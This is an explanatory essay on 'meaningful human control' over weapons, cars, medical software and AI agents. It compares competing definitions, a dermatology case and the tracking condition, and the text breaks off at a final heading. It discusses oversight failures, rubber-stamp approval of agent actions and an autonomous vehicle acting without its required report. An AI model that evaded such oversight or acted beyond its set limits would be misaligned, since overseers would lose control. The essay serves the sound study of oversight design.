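# Meaningful Human Control over AI Systems: What It Means, What Interfaces Must Provide, and Where Control Is Lost

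## Where the phrase comes from and the basic ideas behind it

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging how people and machines share decisions. People meet it when they control a system well enough to direct what it does and fairly be held responsible for the result. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers now also apply it to cars, medical robots and decision software. They disagree about the exact conditions, but many start from the same case, which shows why "human control" alone is too weak a standard.

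In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre use an example to show what "meaningful" excludes. A person sits in a room with instructions to press a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The operator causes every shot but has almost no control over the weapon, because nothing in the room shows where it is pointed, who is standing near the target or whether the light came on by mistake.

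The philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) described an earlier version of the case in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, where a poorly trained person watches a list of targets stream across a screen and presses a button to authorise each attack. This version is closer to a real workplace because the operator has some information and is officially responsible for verifying it. Asaro thought such a person might do no better than an automaton if they lacked the time to deliberate or the background knowledge to judge the list.

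Relying on a machine for information does not by itself rule out meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre compare the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, the decision may take seconds, and a computer steers the missile after launch. They still count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this particular attack is lawful. An observer might see much the same thing in the cockpit as in the room with the bulb, a signal followed by a hand movement. The comparison does not settle the harder question of how few seconds are too few for judgement.

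### The coinage and its spread

Article 36, a British group that campaigns about the harm weapons cause, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 and used it in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British weapons policy. A minister had just told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less strict in a 2011 doctrine note. It wrote that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without asking a human, would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war.

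Article 36 saw that the minister's promise excluded very little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so on a loose reading every weapon is under human control. The group added "meaningful" to close that gap, and applied the phrase to "individual attacks" so that a person could not approve a series of attacks once and leave the rest to the machine. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must at minimum involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

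The ministry and Article 36 also had an underlying disagreement about the law. The ministry treated weighing civilian harm against military advantage as a difficult problem for software. Article 36 answered that the law sets no threshold for software to find, and depends on people who make a moral judgement and could choose otherwise.

The phrase "meaningful human control" added an adjective to a term already in use. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces "human control" to a 2012 US Defense Department directive and, before that, to a 2010 expert statement. It credits the full phrase to the group Article 36, as do Horowitz and Scharre. Moyes (2016), the group's managing partner, also claims the phrase for Article 36 in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, but notes that others use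 it in different ways. The phrase is sometimes misattributed, as in Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which first credits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, and some pages later credits Article 36. The philosophers' own paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), cites Article 36 for the principle and contributes a theory of what it means.

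Governments took to the phrase quickly, and many welcomed it in May 2014 at a meeting on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons. A requirement of control left room for some autonomous functions, which a ban would not have done; people without technical training could understand it; and diplomats did not have to define autonomy.

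The phrase appealed to people partly because it was vague, but its vagueness also had drawbacks. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that speakers were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over the weapon and another control over each strike. Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition the phrase would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

Without the reference to attacks, the phrase could be applied to other technologies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to self-driving cars, citing a fatal 2016 crash in which a car's software misidentified a large white truck as sky. The 2024 handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers automated transport, recommender and decision-support systems, robots in medicine and care, and the military. They also warn against overrating human control, because a self-driving car cannot drive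 drunk and people are safer in some tasks when the machine has more independence.

### Automation, autonomy and learned rules

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. Dishwashers and autopilots both fit this definition.

The meaning of "autonomy" is less settled. Asaro reports that engineers distinguish automated machines, which repeat a structured routine with little feedback, like a dishwasher, from autonomous ones, which use sensor data to work in open and changing surroundings, like a self-driving car. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a different usage, in which a self-driving car is merely automated because it follows rules, and "autonomous" describes machines whose behaviour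 nobody can directly predict by inspecting their code.

Scharre and Horowitz trace the confusion to people using the word "autonomy" for three separate things: how the machine relates to a human controller, how complex it is, and which task it performs. They give the example of a toaster and a land mine, both simple mechanical switches that work without a human once someone has set them. They differ only in the task, which is what makes the land mine dangerous. In its simplest sense, autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, so it makes little sense to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

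How the machine got its rules also matters. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses an existing munition, the sensor-fused weapon. Its sensors search an area that a commander picks shortly before launch, and it strikes the first object that fits programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Anyone can raise this objection because a person wrote the rule down. A commander who knows the rule can keep the weapon away from roads, and an engineer can change the rule.

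A machine-learning system contains no such written rule. Its developers supply examples, such as many thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples. In a deep neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, these numbers jointly produce each output, and usually no single number represents anything as definite as a hot engine. Abbink and colleagues note that even the designers of such systems struggle to understand how a given output came about. Tests show how often the system errs on cases like the test cases, but they do not give the operator a rule to apply to the case at hand.

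Older automation was easier in this respect. Liu and Xu describe industrial robots with logic that engineers could read and rewrite. In 2012, Asaro could still describe autonomous systems as following almost entirely fixed instructions, with learning confined to narrow calculations. That description does not fit a system built around a learned model.

### Supervisors, loops and agents

Engineers were studying people in charge of automatic machines long before anyone spoke of meaningful human control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes what happens when a computer comes between a human operator and the process they control. One cycle of command and feedback then becomes two. In the inner cycle the computer adjusts the process and reads the measurements. In the outer one the person gives the computer its goals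 and reads what it reports back. This arrangement is supervisory control, and it leaves the person with six tasks:

- planning what the computer should do;
- instructing it;
- monitoring it while it works;
- noticing when it fails or finishes;
- intervening, whether in an emergency, to take over by hand or to reprogram it;
- learning from experience.

Sheridan's undated essay *Automation* gives much the same list, with diagnosing problems in place of noticing them. The person with the light bulb does almost none of this. They plan nothing, have no means of noticing a failure, and can intervene only by disobeying.

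A second set of terms classifies systems by the person's role in the "loop", the cycle in which the system reaches and carries out a decision. Asaro traces "human in the loop" to human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Scharre and Horowitz give the usual meanings. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's input before continuing. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

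These labels, like autonomy, apply to individual tasks. For example, a car may drive itself while the passenger still chooses the destination. For weapons, Asaro breaks the decision into the US Air Force's six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and says that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on only two of them, choosing the target and starting the attack.

A person in the loop does not always have more control than a person on the loop. The button-presser is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. At least 30 countries have defensive systems against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. These attacks can come too fast for a person to approve each shot, so the crew is on the loop. Horowitz and Scharre argue that these crews do have meaningful control, because people set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, supervise it and turn it off when it no longer suits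 the situation. Their argument holds only if the crew can effectively supervise the system. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision is so limited that the human might as well be out of the loop.

The same terms apply to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using software tools. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, opens files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. This is supervisory control, with the agent between the user and the files, but the agent does much of the planning that Sheridan assigned to the human. The user can approve every step, watch and interrupt, or come back when the work is done. A user who approves every request without reading it is in the loop in the same way as the button-presser.

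### Three questions inside "control"

People who argue over whether someone had control of a system often mean different things by "control". One may mean that the person could affect the outcome, another that the person understood enough to do so well, and a third that it would be fair to hold the person responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find all three concerns behind the phrase "meaningful human control", and a person can have control in one of these senses but not in another.

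The button-presser has the power to affect the outcome. A commander who launches a sensor-fused weapon has it only until the launch, and afterwards has no say in what the weapon strikes within the area. Some campaigners have wanted every attack to be stoppable once under way. Horowitz and Scharre object that nobody could ever recall a thrown stone, and that trained people who know how a weapon behaves can exercise their control before they release it. The objection works for a stone, whose path is short and familiar, but it is weaker for machines that run for longer and in less familiar places, because the person has to foresee more at the start. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe another problem, in which people can change some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally.

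A person can have the power to control a system without understanding it. A driver whose car steers itself may be free to take the wheel at any moment but not know that the software cannot handle the road ahead. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, even a substantial and intentional contribution may fall short of meaningful control if the person cannot understand what the system is capable of, or lacks the psychological capacity to respond. Conversely, a driver may see exactly what is wrong but be unable to do anything about it. Abbink and colleagues mention drivers who get control back from a partly automated car with too little time to react.

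Fair responsibility requires some of both, but the law does not always require them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An organisation can therefore always find somebody to name as responsible. If that person lacked the relevant control, holding them responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

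Asaro takes a slightly different view. He writes that people who decide without enough time or information remain accountable, but that we are less inclined to hold them responsible, and he criticises whoever designed a system that was likely to put them in that position. Sometimes nobody further up had enough knowledge or control either, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Horowitz and Scharre cite a case that raises this worry. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. They argue that in such a failure, people built, tested and deployed the weapon, but the human controller did not choose the targets it hit.

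## The main definitions compared

Most definitions of meaningful human control are overlapping lists of conditions. Nearly all of them require a person who knows enough and can act in time. They differ over who that person is, how much they must know, and whether the purpose is to prevent harm or to ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible for it.

### Definitions from the weapons debate

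In 2013, Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the target was suggested and the likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots, proposed a much stricter standard. Horowitz and Scharre quote its demand for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", along with the ability to react to any changes since the attack was planned. ICRAC also wanted time for deliberation and a way to call off the attack quickly.

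Horowitz and Scharre rejected "full" and kept "adequate", which they took to mean enough for a person to judge whether the attack is lawful. Their own definition has three components:

- Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that they are acting lawfully.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have had proper training, so that people can control its use effectively.

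Horowitz and Scharre leave accountability off their list because they expect it to follow from the other conditions, since a commander who decides consciously and with enough information can answer for the decision. No single person needs all the information. A pilot may rely on the lawyers and staff who approved a target, and each of them answers for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether people must control each attack or whether control can rest with the higher-level commander who writes the rules of engagement.

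Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats at the UN talks, took a firm position on that question. They first list four elements of human control over any technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
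- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable "to a certain standard".

Each element has its own conditions. Reliable technology should degrade gracefully, so that a malfunction does not become a catastrophe. Transparent technology lets a user find out which goals and subgoals led to an action. The user must start the system while the information used to make that decision is still relevant.

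An automatic cut-out would satisfy Roff and Moyes's condition on intervention, because they accept intervention by "another system, process, or human" and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. For very fast systems, the definition requires human involvement only in the decision to start the system and in accountability afterwards.

Roff and Moyes present these elements as ways to increase control and regard the minimum amount of each as a political choice, but they do set a minimum for weapons. A person must make a legal judgement about every attack at the tactical level, that of individual engagements, so a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough. A weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order. They concede that the law gives no practical definition of where one attack ends, so a weapon that spends a day striking scattered vehicles of one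 type might be carrying out one attack or fifty. They want the requirement of control to stop armed forces from stretching the word "attack" to cover such cases.

Boardman and Butcher, two British defence researchers, wrote a more general definition for NATO in 2019. In Liu and Xu's summary, people have meaningful control when they can make informed choices in enough time to influence an AI system, and so achieve a result they want or reduce present or future harm. This definition does not refer to weapons or the law, so it transfers easily to other fields, but it also omits accountability.

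Boardman and Butcher distinguish meaningful control, which serves ethical and legal obligations, from effective control, which serves the success of the task. The two can conflict, as they would if missile defence crews had to approve every shot.

### What makes oversight effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and work backwards from it. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if they know about it, can carry it out and want to. This gives four conditions, all of them necessary and together sufficient:

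- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that nobody considers.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve.
- Self-control: the person can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
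- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, with proper regard for the other interests at stake.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. To show why intentions matter, they describe a racist who oversees university admissions software and deliberately overrules it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person meets the other three conditions and is fully responsible for the harm, but the oversight makes the decisions worse. The arrangement would still satisfy an institution that only wanted someone to hold responsible.

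The weapons definitions contain no such condition, perhaps because armies have other ways of dealing with soldiers who act in bad faith. The condition is also hard to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, concedes that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

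The definition is least helpful on how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues left this vague on purpose, because a person overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need the freedom to disregard a recommendation. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough, so two inspectors who accept the theory could still disagree about whether oversight in a particular workplace is sufficient.

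### Whose control, over what, and for what purpose

These definitions mostly concern the operator or commander. The philosopher Robbins examines each word of "meaningful human control" to show how many other people might need control, and how many things they might need to control.

"Meaningful" may describe the human, who must be suited to the task. A child is not suited to supervising a self-driving car, nor is an adult without medical training suited to supervising software that reads X-rays. More often the word describes the control. Robbins cites research in which drivers needed an average of 8 to 15 seconds to understand the situation after a signal to take over from the car, which is too long if a crash is one second away. "Meaningful human control" could also mean human control over what is meaningful in life. The worry then is that software will come to decide what makes a good film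 or a good job candidate.

"Human" could refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected by the system. As an example of an affected person, Robbins describes cycling through a city and making eye contact with drivers to check that they have noticed the bicycle. A cyclist loses this small means of control when software drives the car. "Human" could also mean "human-like", in which case a machine might count as being in control if it responded to moral reasons as people do. Robbins reads part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory this way, and doubts that such control is possible or desirable.

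People may want control over a system's outputs, its inputs, the places where others may use it, or the data behind it. One program for detecting skin cancer won praise for matching dermatologists, but researchers later found that only ten of the 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour showed darker skin. A doctor who knew this could give the program's answers less weight for dark-skinned patients, but would be unlikely to discover it by checking answers one at a time. Robbins sets no threshold for a system to pass or fail, so the analysis works better as a checklist than as a test. It does show why a definition limited to the operator can miss decisions that other people made much earlier.

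Davidovic, also a philosopher, argues that nobody can choose among these kinds of control before saying what the control is for. If the purpose is safety, evidence should determine when to involve a person, and the best point may be the decision to deploy the system, before it produces any output. Some people who want control to protect human dignity want a human to make the final decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. If the purpose is democratic legitimacy, the people affected need some of the control. For instance, a prisoner whom software has rated likely to reoffend would need to understand the rating well enough to challenge it.

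Davidovic thinks responsibility leaves an institution more freedom, because the institution can assign it at several points in a system's life. Davidovic even allows arbitrary assignments if they are clear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility should be fair. Davidovic partly answers this problem by adding that the responsible person probably needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the output. Few assignments could then be arbitrary.

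The last purpose on Davidovic's list is public trust in an institution, for which the appearance of control may be enough. A backup driver who never prevents a crash may still reassure pedestrians. Davidovic sets aside whether reassurance is a good reason to have a backup driver, but there seems to be little reason to call it control.

An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives some support for letting purpose guide design. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The paper concludes that designers should give people knowledge and real options if oversight is meant to prevent unethical outcomes, but that these may matter less if the aim is better performance. However, the findings only concern how people perceived their own part, and people can be to blame even if they feel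 uninvolved.

### Control, oversight and command

Some authors think the problem is the word "control" itself, or people using it interchangeably with "oversight". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate the two by timing and level. Control consists of technical and operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to avoid future failures. For example, a limit that stops a program from making large payments is control, while an audit of last month's payments is oversight.

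Oversight can help prevent harm only if it is backed by some form of control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an alarm that alerts a person when a system behaves unusually, which is useless unless the person can then intervene. Control in turn requires either that somebody has defined in advance what the system may do or that a person judges its behavior as it happens. A car's fuel injection works too fast for human supervision, but engineers can still control it because they know the system and can specify its limits. They have no such complete specification for an AI system that works on open-ended tasks.

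The main argument for the distinction is honesty. If a law requires "oversight" without saying which kind, a company can review its records once a month and let the public believe that a person is preventing mistakes. In the LessWrong forum post *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI*, Manheim hopes that better standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight that is not happening or may not be possible.

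The terms do not match general usage, however. EU law and Sterz and colleagues both use "human oversight" for someone who can intervene while a system runs, which Manheim and Homewood would largely call control. In Manheim and Homewood's own factory example, the boundary depends on how managers define the system. A quality inspector provides oversight if managers treat the inspector and the automated production line as separate, but is a human in the loop if they treat both as one system. Manheim and Homewood consider this a management decision with practical effects and ask managers to document it. Under either definition, the customer needs the inspector to be able to stop a faulty product before it leaves the factory.

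Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a different replacement for meaningful human control, intended for armed forces. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. They argue that such control defeats the purpose of autonomous machines, because an enemy can jam the radio link that intervention depends on, and a machine that waits for approval loses its advantage in speed. They also note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

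Meaningful human command is an alternative to meaningful human control based on mission command, a doctrine that many Western armies say they follow. Under mission command, the commander states the purpose of a mission, the acceptable risks and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Meaningful human command extends this delegation to machines. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 and modelled the concept on advance care directives, in which patients record their wishes about future treatment.

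Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A commander sends a wounded soldier to surgery in an autonomous vehicle, chooses one of three routes, and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, but the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves on learning of it.

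The story fairly illustrates the problem of broken radio links, since a vehicle that had to wait for permission would have left the soldier stranded. It also assumes the hardest part, that the machine balances the soldier's life, concealment and delay as the commander would have done. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and speak of the commander's "confidence" instead. A human subordinate who misreads an order can answer for the mistake, but if a machine misreads one, responsibility returns to a commander who may have been out of contact. Hepworth and colleagues deny that this leaves a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. But people can take part in those decisions without any of them knowing enough to deserve the blame.

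### Whether ordinary military practice meets the definitions

The legal scholar Ekelhof objected that ordinary military operations already fail the strict definitions, even without autonomous weapons. Armed forces spread their decisions over a long targeting process with many participants, so a single operator rarely has complete control.

In Horowitz and Scharre's example of an air strike on a fixed target, commanders, lawyers and staff have usually chosen and approved the target before the pilot takes off. Sensors and computers find it during the flight and help to guide the bomb. The pilot has nothing like the "full" awareness that ICRAC demanded, and Horowitz and Scharre note that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult. They conclude that a definition people have rarely or never met in war cannot show what is new about autonomy, and that states would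 not adopt it.

They solve this by choosing a standard that accepted practice can meet. The drawback is that existing practice then becomes the measure of what is acceptable. Roff and Moyes leave open whether existing practice is acceptable, because people's control over existing weapons is already limited. Long use does not show that a practice is acceptable, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most of the world's states agreed to ban them.

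Another reply keeps the demanding standard but applies it to the whole organisation. The analysts, lawyers, commander and pilot may together know everything that a strict definition requires of one person. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* suggests something similar when it urges experts to trace human judgement through a weapon's whole life cycle. This works well for the planned air strike, because somebody examined that target. It works less well for a weapon that finds its own target after launch, because it may hit an object that nobody in the organisation has looked at. If the standard no longer applies to individual attacks, it also comes close to the loose promise that Article 36 objected to.

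Ekelhof's objection is therefore strong against any definition that expects one operator to know and do everything, but it does not show that control spread across many people is sufficient.

### A doctor with ten seconds

A medical case shows how the definitions differ. An experienced dermatologist opens a photograph of a mole that software has labelled harmless. The screen shows the picture, the label and two buttons, "confirm" and "reject". After ten seconds the doctor confirms, and the patient goes home without further tests. The patient has dark skin. The doctor knows the software's overall error rate, but not that its training pictures included almost no dark skin. The "reject" button works, but anyone who uses it must write a report, and the clinic's schedule leaves little time for that.

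No definition sets a minimum time for a decision, and ten seconds may be enough. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflex as a real decision when somebody hits a stop button just before a robot injures a worker. They also expect physicians with more experience of a disease to be better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. Here, the doctor lacks a fact that more time with the photograph would not supply. The report matters too, because Sterz and colleagues suspect that people may let an output stand if they would have to justify overruling it in writing.

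As with the fighter pilot, relying on a machine is not itself the fault. Doctors act on blood tests without knowing how the analyser works, because other people have checked that it works for patients like theirs. At this clinic, nobody had checked the software in that way. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents, recommends that organisations assign oversight only if they also provide the necessary time, training, authority and expertise. This doctor has the expertise and the formal authority, but lacks the time and any training in the software's weak points. If the clinic explained the gap in the training data and allowed time for doubtful cases, a ten-second confirmation of a clear case could satisfy most of the definitions.

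The table applies each definition to the case as it stands. For the weapons definitions, sound medical practice takes the place of lawfulness.

| Definition | How it applies to the doctor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | The decision is conscious, but the doctor knows too little about the software to judge whether relying on it is sound. | Fails on information and training |
| Roff and Moyes | The doctor can intervene before the patient leaves and is accountable, but has inaccurate information about the technology. | Weak control; they set no general pass mark |
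| Boardman and Butcher | There is time to influence the outcome, but the choice is not an informed one. | Fails |
| Sterz and colleagues | The doctor has causal power, self-control and good intentions, but lacks epistemic access to this risk. | Not effective, and not morally responsible for missing this risk; the clinic may be, if it knew |
| Robbins | The doctor is a suitable person with too little knowledge. The developer controlled the training data, and the patient controls nothing. | No single verdict; several people lack control |
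| Davidovic | For safety, the clinic should compare error rates with and without the check. For responsibility, the doctor needs grounds for believing the label. For democratic legitimacy, the patient needs a way to challenge it. | Depends on the purpose |
| Manheim and Homewood | The check comes before the harm, so it has the form of control. If the clinic expects routine approval, it is only "a veneer of human oversight". A later audit of missed cancers would be oversight. | Control in form, doubtful in substance |
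| Hepworth and colleagues | What matters is who decided which patients the software may assess and when it must refer a case to a doctor. Nobody set a limit for dark skin. | Fails before the doctor opens the picture |

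## Tracking: the system must respond to human reasons

Most definitions of meaningful human control concern what a person knows and can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that, if the morally important facts changed or the people behind the system had other reasons for acting, the system's behaviour would change to match. They call this condition tracking, and they hold that no system is under meaningful human control without it. Their other condition, tracing, concerns whether somebody understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

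### Guidance control

The idea comes from a dispute about free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible for an action only if they have a special power to escape the causes acting on them. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes, as long as those causes are of the right kind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism without trying to settle the dispute. On this view, responsibility depends on how a decision comes about, so people can still be responsible when a machine takes part in the process. Handing any decision to a machine might end responsibility if it required a power that only humans have.

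The tracking condition draws on a theory that Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998, which makes responsibility depend on "guidance control". In a standard illustration, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if the learner had tried to go left, but never needs to. The learner is responsible for the turn because they steered the car, even though they could not have gone anywhere else. Responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. The mechanism must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. The ownership requirement later becomes the tracing condition.

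A mechanism is reason-responsive if it enables the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them, across a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic, for example, might see someone in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk. They accept that they ought to help, but the phobia makes it so difficult to go outside that this reason doesn't affect what they do. Powerful drugs, brain injuries and addiction can excuse people in similar ways. For Fischer and Ravizza, the person must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but need act on them only in some.

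To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine how it would behave in other circumstances. The person need not be able to bring those circumstances about, because they only reveal a disposition the mechanism already has, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the mechanism beyond the brain to include the instruments and software that people use to decide and act. An autonomous system can therefore be part of it. For a weapon, the mechanism includes the sensors, the interface and the operators, and it must respond to reasons as a whole. If it does not, people cause the result without having rational control over it, much as they do when acting under a phobia or a drug.

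The analogy needs a stricter standard for machines than for people. A theory of blame doesn't have to require that people always act on good reasons, because someone who acts on them some of the time can fairly be blamed for ignoring them the rest of the time. A car has to brake for pedestrians reliably, because one that brakes only some of the time is dangerous regardless of who is to blame.

### What would happen if things were different

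Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge for a more precise test. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and Nozick wanted to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. For example, a television viewer sees Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. It starts to rain, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, sure that he is champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer had good grounds for the belief, but it is true only by luck because it was based on last year's match.

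Nozick's account explains what is missing. To know that something is so, a person must believe it, it must be true, and two conditionals must hold:

- If it were not so, the person would not believe it.
- If it were so, the person would believe it.

The viewer's belief fails the test because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost.

These conditionals differ from a summary of past results. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees in a room that has always been at 20 degrees. Every reading so far has been correct, but the thermometer would still show 20 if the room were at 25. The record of readings can't reveal the fault until the temperature changes.

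In the military version, a system reports whether children are present at a target. If there were no children, it should not report any, and if there were, it should. Tracking also requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, not just to the facts. A weapon would fail this condition if it recognised children perfectly but fired anyway, or if it had instructions to spare children but could not tell them from adults. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also imagine that the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the commander might regard as a legitimate target. The system's behaviour should then change along with the commander's reasons.

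The system must respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so good behaviour that nobody can check does not meet this requirement. A system may still work with probabilities, as long as it responds well enough for its purpose.

What people know about a system can also affect whether it tracks the facts for them. Suppose a cockpit gauge always shows 10 per cent more fuel than is in the tank. Only a crew experienced enough to know this can work out the true level from the gauge.

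### Wolves, huskies and snow

An example with invented figures shows why a good test score is not enough. A test set has 100 photographs of wolves, 95 of them taken on snow, and 100 of huskies, 5 of them on snow. A program that ignores the animal and answers "wolf" whenever it finds snow scores 95 per cent. If the wolves and huskies swapped backgrounds, the same program would score 5 per cent.

| Invented test set | Wolves on snow | Huskies on snow | Correct answers from the snow rule |
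|---|---|---|---|
| Original backgrounds | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 95 wolves and 95 huskies: 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Swapped backgrounds | 5 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 5 wolves and 5 huskies: 10 of 200, or 5% |

The snow rule fails Nozick's test even for most of the pictures it gets right. If a husky stood in the wolf's place, the program would still answer "wolf". A program that bases its answer on the animal and gets 90 per cent right on either background tracks the species much better, but a buyer who compared scores on the original pictures would choose the snow rule. An accuracy score depends on which situations are common in the test pictures. Nozick's conditionals also cover situations missing from those pictures, which an operator may meet on the first day.

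Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using posts from internet discussion groups. It scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts, partly by using clues such as authors' names. A second version, trained without many of these clues, scored 88.6 per cent. But on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the original program scored 57.3 per cent, not much better than chance, while the second version scored 69.0 per cent.

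The wolves and huskies come from another experiment in the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a simple classifier to have a fault, to find out whether people would notice it. They used 20 training pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead describe a program that classified new pictures without fail until its dependence on snow was discovered.

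The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The program got eight right but misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might use. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations that marked the parts of each image that led to the program's answer. Afterwards, only three trusted the program, and 25 mentioned the snow.

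The experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time. The classifier was also crude by today's standards, so the experiment does not show that people could find a similar fault in a current model. But it does show how easily people can miss a fault when a program also gives correct answers. More than a third of these trained students trusted the program even after seeing both kinds of mistake.

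Sorting animals involves only the factual half of tracking. When more is at stake, a factual failure is also a moral one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a British naval defence system that, by their account, classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands War because the missile was French, although Argentina had fired it. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the system responded to the type of missile instead of who had launched it.

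### Control without an operator

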